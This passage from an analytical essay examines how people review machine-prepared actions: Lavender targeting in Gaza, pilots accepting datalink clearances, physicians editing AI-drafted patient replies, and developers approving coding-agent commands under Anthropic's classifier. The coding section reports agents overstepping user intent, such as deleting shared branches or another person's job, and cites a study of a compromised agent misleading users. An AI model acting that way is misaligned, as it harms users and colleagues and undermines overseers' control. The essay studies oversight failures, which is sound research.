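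The check was sensible because it was quick and, if the assumption about women was right, rejected almost no valid targets. But it was the only check the officers had. Testing more attributes would usually take longer, since an analyst can't establish who now owns a phone by listening for a few seconds. A 20-second limit therefore restricts what a reviewer can check, but extra time helps only if the reviewer has other questions to ask and the records to answer them.

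### The 10% error rate

If the officers' account is right, the army made its main decision when it accepted the results of the sample. After that, officers using Lavender acted more on authority granted in advance than on their own judgment of each proposal, and their review before each strike was a brief formality. One source told Abraham that even when officers weren't sure the machine was right about a person, they knew that "statistically it's fine".

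Some of the officers defended this. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and has to accept some mistakes. B. may well be right that grieving, angry people judge worse than software. That supports using the software to propose names, but it doesn't justify failing to have a calmer reviewer look at the evidence when a mistake could kill a whole family.

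The 10% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Sampling error is a minor problem. If the sample had 300 names, a measured error rate of 10% would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 7% to 13%. The larger problem is what the checkers counted as correct. According to Abraham, they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government. A clerk or police officer might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its armed wing, and the military, in its own statement, bases its right to attack on membership of an armed group or direct participation in the fighting. One source said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defense workers, which would make this confusion more likely.

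The error rate would probably rise whenever officers lowered the threshold, because the people they added resembled known militants less. Someone would have to repeat the sample to detect this. The officers said that the army also stopped its usual checks after strikes on junior targets, so it often didn't know whether it had killed the intended man, let alone whether he had been a militant. The sample tested only the software, and none of the sources describes a seeded test of the reviewers, which would have shown how little the remaining check could catch.

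Marking a person wasn't the same as bombing him, so we can't take 10% of 37,000 and conclude that Israel killed 3,700 people by mistake. The sources also disagree about how long the bombing of marked people lasted. One officer, E., told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. Another said that the tracking programs did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks into the war.

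### How much of the account others have confirmed

The claims about Lavender and the Gospel have quite different kinds of support.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The military uses the Gospel to generate targets | Its own public statement |
| Lavender exists and helps analysts study suspected militants | The military's statement and its spokesman's remarks |
| Software ranks people by likeness to known militants | A military lecture and slides; the military denies using AI to identify militants |
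| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers; the military denies that such a kill list exists |
| About 10% of those marked were wrong | Anonymous officers, describing an internal check |
| Reviewers checked only the target's sex | Anonymous officers; the military says that analysts examine each target independently |
| The review took about 20 seconds | B.'s description of his own work |

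In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, the data seemed to come from systems for monitoring people's movements and projecting civilian harm from attacks in particular areas. This supports the officers' claim that software estimated civilian harm, but it does not show how anyone reviewed the names Lavender generated. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

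In September 2026, Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presents the film as the testimony of those responsible for the killing of civilians. According to NAZA Documentary, a website promoting the film, 24 intelligence officers testify in it. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports that they too are anonymous. Twenty-four witnesses are harder to dismiss than six, but both accounts come from the same journalist, and some of the officers may appear in both.

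Academic papers have added more legal argument than new facts. In June 2026 Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, published an analysis concluding that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. Rehak cites journalists for the kinds of data the software uses. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, also repeats the 10% figure from earlier reports. The legal conclusions may well be right, but they depend on whether the officers described the practice accurately.

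*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. It also cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems.

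## Pilots and physicians who approve prepared actions

Researchers have run seeded tests on airline pilots and physicians who approve prepared actions. The stakes were far lower than in a bombing campaign, but the tests show how trained people come to approve bad proposals and help separate the reasons they do so.

### How a clearance loads into the flight computer

Air traffic controllers tell pilots what route, altitude and speed to fly. They traditionally give these instructions, called *clearances*, by radio. The pilot reads the clearance back and types any new route into the flight computer, which navigates the aircraft and can steer it through the autopilot. With *data link*, the controller sends the clearance as a text message, and the pilots can usually load a new route by pressing a button. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists shorter exchanges and fewer voice errors among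 the benefits. *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, guidance from the pilots' union ALPA, adds that loading a route this way eliminates typing mistakes.

L3Harris, a company that supports the FAA's datalink program, describes the procedure for route messages in its *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026). Each pilot reads the message silently, and the two then agree on what it means. They press LOAD, check the new route for gaps and discrepancies, and execute it before sending ACCEPT to the controller. If they can't load the route or don't like it, they send REJECT and resolve the matter by radio.

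Pilots release the new route by executing it, and the aircraft stays on its old route until they do, so this is a consent system. A timer alerts the controller if no answer has arrived, and it runs longer for messages that load a route, to give the crew time to check. The FAA also adds a line of text showing the part of the route that changed, so that pilots can compare it with what the computer loaded. But text longer than 256 characters loses its middle section, and some cockpit displays show only the words "CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE" until the pilot loads the route.

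The prepared action doesn't always match the message. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (August 2026) warns that on some aircraft the LOAD button appears but does not load a change to the arrival route, so the pilots have to enter the arrival by hand. On others, the computer may pick the wrong waypoint when two have the same name. Loading a full reroute may also delete the wind, temperature and performance data that the crew entered earlier.

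Confusion over names has killed people, as in the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, described in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001). The crew had clearance to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered only "R", which the computer matched to a beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost all the way around while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice. Data link would have spared them the typing, but a computer can still produce the same kind of error by loading the wrong one of two beacons that share a name.

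A clearance can also be out of date. In September 2017 a fault kept a climb instruction from reaching the crew of an Alaska Airlines flight, according to Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3*. A power reset on the aircraft's next flight cleared the fault, the old message appeared as a new clearance, and the crew climbed 1,000 feet. A timer that rejected late messages would have prevented the climb.

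On some Airbus aircraft, the screen alternates between "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY" when air traffic control hasn't answered a pilot's request for seven and a half minutes. L3Harris reports that some pilots mistook this for approval and changed course without clearance.

### The conflicts that pilots missed

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots notice when they should withhold consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to a series of clearances. Every descent contained a different conflict, so each was in effect a seeded test. The experiment varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display design.

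Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define the types of conflict:

- In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance badly. It does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the job in an unexpected way.

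Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the flight computer page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike. The figure covers only that error and only the pilots who opened the page. The miss rate among all pilots would be higher if some never opened it.

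Changing the landing runway shows most clearly why extra actions are so hard to catch. On some aircraft, entering a new runway makes the flight computer delete the altitude restrictions for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent profile. But if the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. The pilot checks that the requested runway has been entered, but nothing prompts them to check another page for the deleted restrictions.

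A pilot's ordinary check is much more likely to catch an error when the automation does too little than when it does too much. A pilot who looks for the new runway and doesn't find it knows something is wrong. When the automation takes an extra action, the pilot still finds the expected result and isn't looking for the other change.

Olson reports that pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft when clearances loaded automatically into the flight computer and autopilot controls. They were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to diagnose an autopilot fault because they didn't know their starting altitude. Typing in the altitude is tedious, but it probably makes a pilot compare it with the altimeter.

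Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were less likely to notice that the data link system was behaving wrongly than pilots with either fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on the same factors, reports that pilots who highly trusted air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, as one would expect. Pilots who had little trust in the automation also did worse. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of the machine may therefore not help much if they still don't know where to look. The pilots who distrusted the automation may also have understood it less well.

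The flights were simulated, with 30 pilots on one type of aircraft, and cockpit displays have changed since. But a pilot who meets a conflict in one descent after another has good reason to become wary, so the number of misses is striking.

### Pilots prefer to give consent

Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots in *Automation management strategies*. The pilots strongly preferred consent to both veto and full automation, mainly because they wanted control. They had some reason to want it, since 78.2% had been surprised by automation at some point.

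Pilots' preference for consent weakened, and they leaned towards veto, when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical. The experiment found that time pressure also made pilots' consent less informed.

But these results don't support veto. A pilot who looks at a proposal and misses the conflict lets it through under either arrangement. Veto is worse when the pilot is too busy to look, because the aircraft then follows the new instruction instead of keeping to the old one. Together, the survey and the experiment suggest that people can value the power to refuse and still use it badly.

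Rejecting a prepared action can also be hard work. Olson cites a study of pilots in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation came from reprogramming it rather than from taking over by hand. A pilot who rejects a prepared plan often has to prepare another with less time left.

### Bias, expectations and poor feedback

The experiments point to three causes of wrongful approval, only one of which is bias, though people often use *automation bias* to mean any approval of what a machine proposes.

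In the strict sense, automation bias means that a reviewer gives a machine's recommendation too much weight and accepts it despite available evidence against it. A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning), comes close to isolating this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

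| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the image on the screen in every case, so they didn't lack information. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm, because the middle column includes the help that a correct suggestion gives. Even so, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses much less accurate than they were without AI.

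In expectation-driven checking, by contrast, the reviewer judges the evidence properly but looks only where a problem seems possible. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead check the indications that would confirm the automation is doing what they expect. This is efficient, and nobody could recheck everything after every button press. But it fails when the error is somewhere else, as in the example of the deleted altitude restrictions, where the pilot never sees evidence of the error.

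Poor feedback is a fault in the display. The flight computer holds a lot of data but shows only a little at a time, so a pilot has to realize that a piece of information matters and remember which page it is on. Even pilots on the right page, like those who overlooked the error on the cluttered page, can easily miss a change that isn't highlighted.

The formula for the catch rate in the Gaza case, c = sd, needs one more term to cover all three. Here s covers errors that would show up anywhere the reviewer actually looks, and d is still the chance of noticing them. Let a be the chance that a reviewer who has noticed an error acts on it instead of deferring to the machine. Then

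c = sda

Expectation-driven checking lowers s, poor feedback lowers d, and automation bias lowers a. Suppose a reviewer looks in the right place half the time (s = 0.5), notices three in four of the errors there (d = 0.75, roughly the figure for the cluttered page), and acts on four in five of those (a = 0.8). The catch rate is then 30%. The table shows how it changes if a designer eliminates one cause and leaves the others as they are.

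| Cause removed | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Automation bias (a = 1) | 37.5% |
| Poor feedback (d = 1) | 40% |
| Expectation-driven checking (s = 1) | 60% |

Except for d, these values are invented, and in practice the terms affect one another. For instance, a reviewer who trusts the machine will look in fewer places, which lowers s as well as a. Still, a warning against overtrusting automation may achieve little, because it acts mainly on a, which is already the highest of the three in this example.

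Time pressure can lower all of them. Olson cites a review of experiments, which found that people in a hurry use less information or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. Proposals that are hard to verify have a similar effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check independently. It also finds that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

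*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. A reviewer of prepared actions can make either error, because a proposal can contain a mistake or leave out a necessary step.

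### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many patients write to their physicians through a hospital's website, and some hospitals now have a language model draft the replies. The physician can edit a draft or send it unchanged. Sending takes one click, and the patient receives the message under the physician's authority.

In a 2025 simulation summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check such drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits had removed the problem before they "sent" the reply.

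On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each draft. Only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* notes that the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error.

Anthropic's test of Claude Code users left open whether a few people read everything or everybody reads some of the time. The physicians fit the second pattern, since only one of them caught every error. If a third of them had caught every error and the rest none, six or seven would have had perfect scores. Nearly all of them missed some errors, so replacing a few careless reviewers would not have solved the problem.

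Physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts, so in 22% to 32% they changed something but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that a physician checked the advice against the patient's record, since they may only have softened the tone or added a greeting. A hospital that used its edit rate to measure careful review would overestimate how often it happens.

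Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, though most of the physicians had just let most of the errors through. Reviewers' confidence is evidently a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

In an earlier Mass General Brigham study, *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, researchers judged 7% of AI-drafted replies unsafe if left unedited. If physicians missed two-thirds of those as well, nearly 5% of the replies they sent would be unsafe. This is only a rough estimate, because the models have improved since, an unsafe draft may be easier to spot than the errors in the simulation, and a physician in a real clinic may know the patient.

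Live trials in hospitals don't contradict the simulation, because they don't show how many errors remained after clinicians edited the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, published in 2026, found that clinicians in these trials seldom used the drafts and almost always needed to edit the ones they did use. The simulation gave every physician a draft for every message, whereas clinicians who can ignore drafts will tend to choose the ones they find worth fixing.

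It is unclear how much time AI-drafted replies to patients save. Many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measured savings were inconsistent, and the drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often lacked clinical context and could add editing work. Drafting cuts preparation time (P) but can lengthen review time (R). A physician who has to open the patient's record to check a draft saves only the typing, so the large savings come from skipping that check.

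### How preparation changes the choice

A prepared proposal can also change what people choose. Olson describes a study of an automated aid that suggested new flight plans to pilots. When the aid didn't account for where hazardous weather was heading, pilots often followed its risky suggestions. The plans were easy to accept but hard to check properly because they were complex.

Pre-filled medical orders, in which software enters a drug and dose for a physician to sign, create the same opportunity. Drafted messages provide only indirect evidence about these orders. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give one group of physicians a pre-filled order and another a blank form for the same patients, then compare what each group prescribed. Counting how many physicians sign the pre-filled order would not be enough, since most might have chosen the same drug anyway.

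### What carries over to weapons and network defense

The difference between goal conflicts and implementation conflicts also applies outside the cockpit. An analyst who is asked "Isolate this host?" will probably check whether the computer is infected, which concerns the goal. The analyst is less likely to check whether isolating it will also cut off the payroll system, which concerns implementation. William Odom's 1979 complaint that a nuclear option was aimed at empty silos also concerned implementation. A president with good reason to retaliate could still have approved a plan that did something other than what he expected.

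Training carries over less predictably. It partly protected the radiologists, and a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more radiology training guarded against automation bias, though in a small sample. But even very experienced mammogram readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and pilots with mid-range experience did worse than newcomers. Most people likely to advise an American president on a nuclear strike have practiced the procedure far less than airline pilots have practiced handling clearances.

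Higher stakes ought to make people more careful, but no simulation can show by how much, and these pilots and physicians knew that their mistakes would hurt no one. Real pilots are aboard the aircraft they might endanger, which gives them a stronger personal reason to check than an officer choosing targets from a distant headquarters, though the Cali crew had that reason too and still failed to check.

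The experiments cover only part of the range of time pressure. Time pressure clearly hurt the pilots' performance. Physicians answering messages were under less of it than pilots facing an approaching missile, but they still missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Reviewers in a military headquarters or a security operations center probably need more time to review well, but the physicians' results suggest that more time alone isn't enough.

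How often errors and proposals occur may matter most. The pilots met a conflict in every descent, 22% of the physicians' drafts were flawed, and 24% of the suggestions that the radiologists saw were wrong. Errors may be much rarer in real use, and reviewers would then probably miss a larger share of them. Security analysts and targeting officers who handle dozens of proposals a day also have time to form habits, and their attention may decline over many prompts. A president deciding on a nuclear launch has no such habit and would presumably give the proposal full attention, but would have few expectations to check it against, having never seen the procedure used.

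The pilots, physicians and radiologists could also check some independent evidence, such as the altimeter or the radiology image. An officer who sees only a name and a rating on a screen has much less to check, so the catch rate for that kind of review is probably lower than in these experiments. Pilots can also correct a mistake after approving it, because they can see the aircraft turn the wrong way and take over.

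## Software developers who approve an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI coding agents may approve dozens or even hundreds of prepared actions a day, so they are a good group for studying how repetition affects reviewers. Anthropic's seeded test of these approvals was also much larger than the tests of pilots and physicians. Anthropic used the test to justify handing most of the approvals to software.

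### How a permission prompt works

To fix a bug, a coding agent might search a project's files, edit one of them, install a missing package and run the tests. It does much of this by writing commands, lines of text that tell the computer what to do. The agent shows the user any command that could change something, and runs it only if the user approves. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files, though it could read and search files freely, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Codex, a rival agent from OpenAI, works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and asks when it needs to act outside it. According to OpenAI, the user can approve that one action or every action of the same type for the rest of the session.

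A command can be valid and still go further than the user wanted. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are side versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. To refuse such a command, the user has to compare its details with what they meant. Reviewing the finished code later may not help, because deleting someone's job leaves no trace in the code.

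Most permission prompts are harmless interruptions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, one developer complained, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something." Many users therefore get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python code, which can delete files as easily as a direct command can. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often run with no review.

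### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In Anthropic's test, only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused the planted command. The classifier that now checks Claude Code's actions blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) when Anthropic ran it on them.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The numbers of commands that both allowed and both rejected can be calculated by subtraction.

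| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. With a catch rate c = 0.136 and n = 1,053 testers, the usual 95% interval is

c ± 1.96 √(c(1 − c)/n)

or about 11.5% to 15.7%. This range covers only the luck of which testers the vendor happened to recruit. It doesn't allow for any difference between testers and ordinary users, which could be much larger.

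Judging by the table, having a person review commands after this classifier also seems to add little. If either could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that got past the classifier, rather than 6. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize as dangerous.

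Anthropic's account of the study doesn't give a false-refusal rate for the users or the classifier. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Ordinary users refuse 3% of the commands they see, most of them presumably harmless. As far as these figures can be compared, the classifier catches more dangerous commands and refuses fewer safe ones, so it is better at telling them apart rather than just stricter. But a user who refuses a harmless command may have changed their mind, which isn't an error.

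### Tired testers or different testers

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic says people did worse as sessions got longer, which fits the idea that repeated harmless requests wear down a reviewer's attention.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who approves without reading gets through prompts faster and would be more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the late group may have contained more hasty people from the start.

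To see how strong this effect would have to be to explain the whole decline, suppose nobody tired, careful testers always refused the dangerous command, and hasty ones never did. Careful testers would then make up 17% of the early group and 5% of the late group. Hasty testers would outnumber them by about 4.9 to 1 in the early group and 19 to 1 in the late group. This would happen if hasty testers were about four times as likely as careful ones to be in the late group, which is a large difference but not absurd if sessions had a time limit.

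Anthropic might be able to separate the two explanations with data it already has. Some testers presumably met the dangerous command early and then continued past 50 prompts. If these testers refused it about 17% of the time, they began as careful as everyone else, and the later decline would reflect a loss of attention. If they refused it only about 5% of the time, they were hasty from the beginning. A new study could plant two dangerous commands in each session, one early and one late, and compare each tester's answers.

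*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the early and late decisions of the same people as they reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% for requests from AI agents but fell for requests from humans. The reviewers also put less effort into comments, though the requests weren't getting smaller. Yu and colleagues conclude that reflexive approval under a growing workload fits this pattern better than well-founded trust alone. Because the study followed the same people, differences between reviewers can't explain the change. However, the rise is modest, and approving a pull request is slower and more deliberate than approving a command.

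Among the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve actions without close review more often.

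Attention can also recover. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 programmers who worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks provided, so the programmers could find the defect only by inspecting or testing the code themselves. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. If tiredness were the main influence, they should have done worse in the second round.

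The improvement may not last long without reminders. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but attention seems to depend on how recently the agent made a visible mistake. A user who has just approved 50 harmless commands may therefore be inattentive because they haven't seen a mistake recently, rather than because they are tired.

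Loss of attention probably explains only some of the fall from 17% to 5%, because hasty testers would tend to end up in the late group even if nobody's attention slipped.

### Why users reject so many more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual commands, which Anthropic treats as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. They probably do, since a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the user gets absorbed in something else.

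However, closer reading can't explain the whole gap, because it only adds refusals of bad proposals. If users catch bad commands at the rate the testers did, at most about 22% of commands are bad, so even perfect readers who saw the same mix would refuse no more than that. For refusals of plans to reach 39%, plans must have more faults than commands or give users more to dislike.

A plan has more faults partly because it contains more decisions. Suppose that users object to 3% of individual steps, whether these appear one at a time or in a plan, and reject a plan if they object to any step in it. With k independent steps,

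share of plans rejected = 1 − 0.97ᵏ

For k = 16, this comes to 39%, the share of plans that users would reject if a typical plan had 16 steps and they read plans no more carefully than commands. Real steps aren't independent, and many plans are shorter, so this only illustrates how much bundling steps could raise the rejection rate.

Plans also involve more matters of taste than individual commands do. A developer might prefer a different library or a simpler design, but has little reason to object to the command that runs the tests. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in to stop a risky or destructive command. The three most common reasons are all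 easier to act on when looking at a plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) likewise found that users' standards for a correct result are subjective and can change.

Users can object often to an agent's work even if they refuse few of its commands. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 real coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Developers evidently make many of their objections after seeing a result. They can still have a clumsy function fixed at that point, but it may be too late to recover a deleted database.

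Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. If a user dislikes the approach, refusing one command may only prompt the agent to try another with the same aim. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and planting a dangerous step in a plan would similarly test whether users read plans more closely than individual commands. The result would matter to designers who want people to approve plans instead of individual steps.

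### What independent studies add

No independent group has repeated Anthropic's test, but several have studied similar decisions. Of the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

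Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve its requests to read secret files or run destructive commands. This may be because inspecting the changes gives them something concrete to check, or because cautious people both inspect changes and refuse risky requests.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. People tend to overstate their diligence, so practitioners may catch far fewer problems than these answers suggest. Programmers in the hidden-defect experiment were also overconfident, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the defect.

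That experiment also helps show whether a few reviewers read everything or everyone reads some of the time, a question Anthropic's test left open. Each participant met two hidden defects, although one attempt had no usable result. Sixteen people fixed one defect and missed the other. Since the group fixed 28 of 71, six people must have fixed both and fourteen neither. This is close to what we would expect if everyone had the same 39% chance of fixing each defect, in which case about 17 people would have fixed one, five or six both, and 13 or 14 neither. Skill still mattered, as advanced programmers fixed 57.1% and beginners 16.7%, and two defects per person are too few to rule out substantial differences between people. But as with the physicians, the pattern looks more like inconsistent attention across the whole group than a few diligent people among many careless ones.

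People can do much better than 13.6% in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those 7. They had only 18 prompts to read, and they had good reason to stay alert because more than a third of the proposals overreached.

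Approval rates also varied widely between actions. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user may welcome an offer they didn't ask for. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder task, in which an attacker had compromised the agent, and only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that it was misleading them.

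### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic had a product change to defend, and it also chose the dangerous commands and built the classifier. The commands were "clearly dangerous", the kind that Anthropic designed the classifier to block. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. These facts make an independent repeat more valuable, though they don't make the counts wrong.

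It's also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic calls them paid professional testers in its article but, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), paid developers in the caption of its chart. This matters because a person who doesn't know what a command does can't recognize it as dangerous, however carefully they read it.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so some may reasonably have decided that nothing in the test environment mattered. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. However, the 65 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than their peers for six of seven types of action. Real users with their own work at stake probably refuse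 more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even Yan's participants, whose task was easier, stayed well below 89%.

Anthropic tried to fill this gap with real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions where the classifier did the checking.

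These percentages leave out every session that wasn't flagged. The figure that matters for a user is

share of all sessions with serious harm = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

Ignoring any harm in unflagged sessions, the two arrangements would be equally harmful overall if sessions checked by the classifier were flagged about 2.6 times as often, since 6.3 is about 2.6 times 2.4. Longer sessions give an agent more chances to do something that triggers a flag, so the flagging rates may well differ, but Anthropic doesn't report them.

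Users also chose whether to approve commands manually, and some save manual approval for their riskiest tasks. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each step by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review commands as well as the classifier does, because agents can do more damage on live systems. The comparison in real use is therefore weak evidence for the classifier. The controlled study is much better evidence because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

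### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

In October 2026, two months after making the classifier the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

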